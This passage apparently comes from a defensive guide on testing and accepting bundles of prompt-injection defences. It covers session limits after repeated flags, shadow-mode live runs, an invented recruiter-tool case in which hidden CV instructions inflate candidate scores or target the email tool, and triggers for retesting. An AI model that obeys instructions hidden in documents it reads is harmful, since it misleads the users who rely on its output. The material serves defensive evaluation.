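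Ma and colleagues ran each test once and tested the defences separately. Their results are good evidence that testing with fixed attacks can badly understate risk, but don't predict a bundle's attack success rate (ASR). To measure that, the developer has to let attackers adapt to the whole bundle.

### Closing a session after repeated flags

Attackers usually need many attempts to adapt, so a bundle can hinder them by closing a session after several flagged requests. In Pfister and colleagues' general chatbot game, players who beat the three combined defences needed an average of 42 prompts with GPT-3.5 and 87 with GPT-4. Players who beat only a short instruction in the system prompt needed four or five. In the researchers' replay, a limit of three flags would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all three defences.

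How often legitimate users have their sessions closed depends on what they write about. A limit of three flags would close about 0.1% of ten-message sessions made up of ordinary prompts, but about two thirds of those made up of borderline ones, given the combined defences' false-alarm rates with GPT-4o-mini and assuming the errors are independent.

Pfister and colleagues' own estimates of this burden may be too low because they ignore the clustering of false alarms. But they also assume that users' sessions are as long as attackers'. Real users probably send fewer messages than determined attackers, which would make the estimates too high.

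A session limit can also punish the wrong person. If a candidate hides instructions in a CV, the recruiter loses access, and a few malicious CVs could lock the recruiter out for the day. For indirect injections, the application should count flags against whoever supplied the text. The adaptive attackers in the acceptance test should also face the session limit, and should be allowed to open new sessions if real attackers could.

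### Running the bundle without blocking

In the sixth step, the developer runs the whole bundle on live traffic without letting it block anything, as when setting a guard's threshold, and counts how many of the requests it flags are legitimate. Any existing defences stay on. Ghosh and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for monitoring after release, in which evaluator and defender agents run as "shadow agents".

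This works well for guards that only block. A safety instruction changes the reply itself, so the developer has to generate a second reply for a sample of requests and compare the two. With an agent, only the first flag in a session is fully reliable, because a real block would have changed what the agent did next.

The live run is also the best time to measure delay, because the guards are handling real documents at busy times. This requires running them where they would run in the real application, with the same time limits, rather than on saved logs overnight.

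### An invented acceptance decision

Suppose the developer of the recruiter's tool sets three limits: a residual ASR below 5% against adaptive attackers, a false-positive rate below 1%, and at most 1 second of added delay at the 95th percentile. Each test uses 300 attack goals. The developer expects to run up to three tests and accepts a 5% overall chance of passing a bundle whose true ASR is 5% or more. A bundle therefore passes only if the attackers achieve at most 7 of the 300 goals.

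Bundle X has two classifiers that read attachments and a guard that checks the reply. Bundle Y has one classifier and a rule that takes away the email tool once the model has read a CV, so the recruiter has to send invitations by hand.

| | Limit | Bundle X | Bundle Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals achieved by fixed attacks, of 300 | – | 1 | 5 |
| Goals achieved by adaptive attackers, of 300 | 7 | 33 | 6 |
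| Legitimate requests flagged, of 20,000 | Below 200 | Not tested | 260 |
| Added delay, 95th percentile | 1.0 s | Not tested | 0.4 s |

X does better against the fixed attacks but fails against the adaptive ones, so the developer doesn't run it on live traffic. The six attacks that beat Y all inflated a candidate's score, because none could reach the email tool.

Y flags 1.3% of legitimate requests, which is over the limit. The developer reads the flagged requests and finds that many are CVs from security specialists who mention prompt injection as a skill, so the developer raises the classifier's threshold. This creates a new bundle, which the developer tests on 300 new goals. Adaptive attackers achieve 7 of them, just within the limit. The new bundle flags 140 of the next 20,000 legitimate requests, or 0.7%, and the delay is still 0.4 seconds, so the developer accepts it.

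If the revised bundle had failed, lowering the threshold again would have brought back the false alarms. The developer would then have needed a better classifier or a tool with fewer powers, such as one that shows the recruiter a summary of each CV but no score.

### When to run the selection again

Ghosh and colleagues warn that updates to an agent's model, tools or code can make a risk assessment obsolete soon after it is finished. Five kinds of change should prompt the developer to repeat at least part of the test:

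- A new target model can change how well every defence works. The developer should repeat the whole test, including the removal of one defence at a time, because a sturdier model may no longer need a guard that blocks useful text.
- A new tool gives attackers new goals and may bring in untrusted text by a new route. The attack set needs both before the developer tests again.
- A changed guard model needs its threshold checked again.
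- A new attack needs testing against the current bundle first. The developer has to select again only if it pushes the residual ASR over the limit.
- A shift in traffic, such as a new group of users or a new language, can raise false alarms even if nothing in the application has changed. Another run without blocking will measure this.

Changes to the application's code can matter just as much. In Ghosh and colleagues' research assistant, the two later stages of report writing reduced the average risk score from planted attacks by 68% and 65%. Removing one of these stages to save time might roughly triple the risk, even if the model and defences stayed the same.

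Providers may also update a hosted model without the developer noticing. To detect this, the developer can save a few hundred prompts, along with the guards' scores and the target model's replies, and rerun the prompts every day. A sudden change in the scores, or in how often the model refuses, is a reason to repeat the acceptance test. If the bundle still meets its limits, the developer can keep it.
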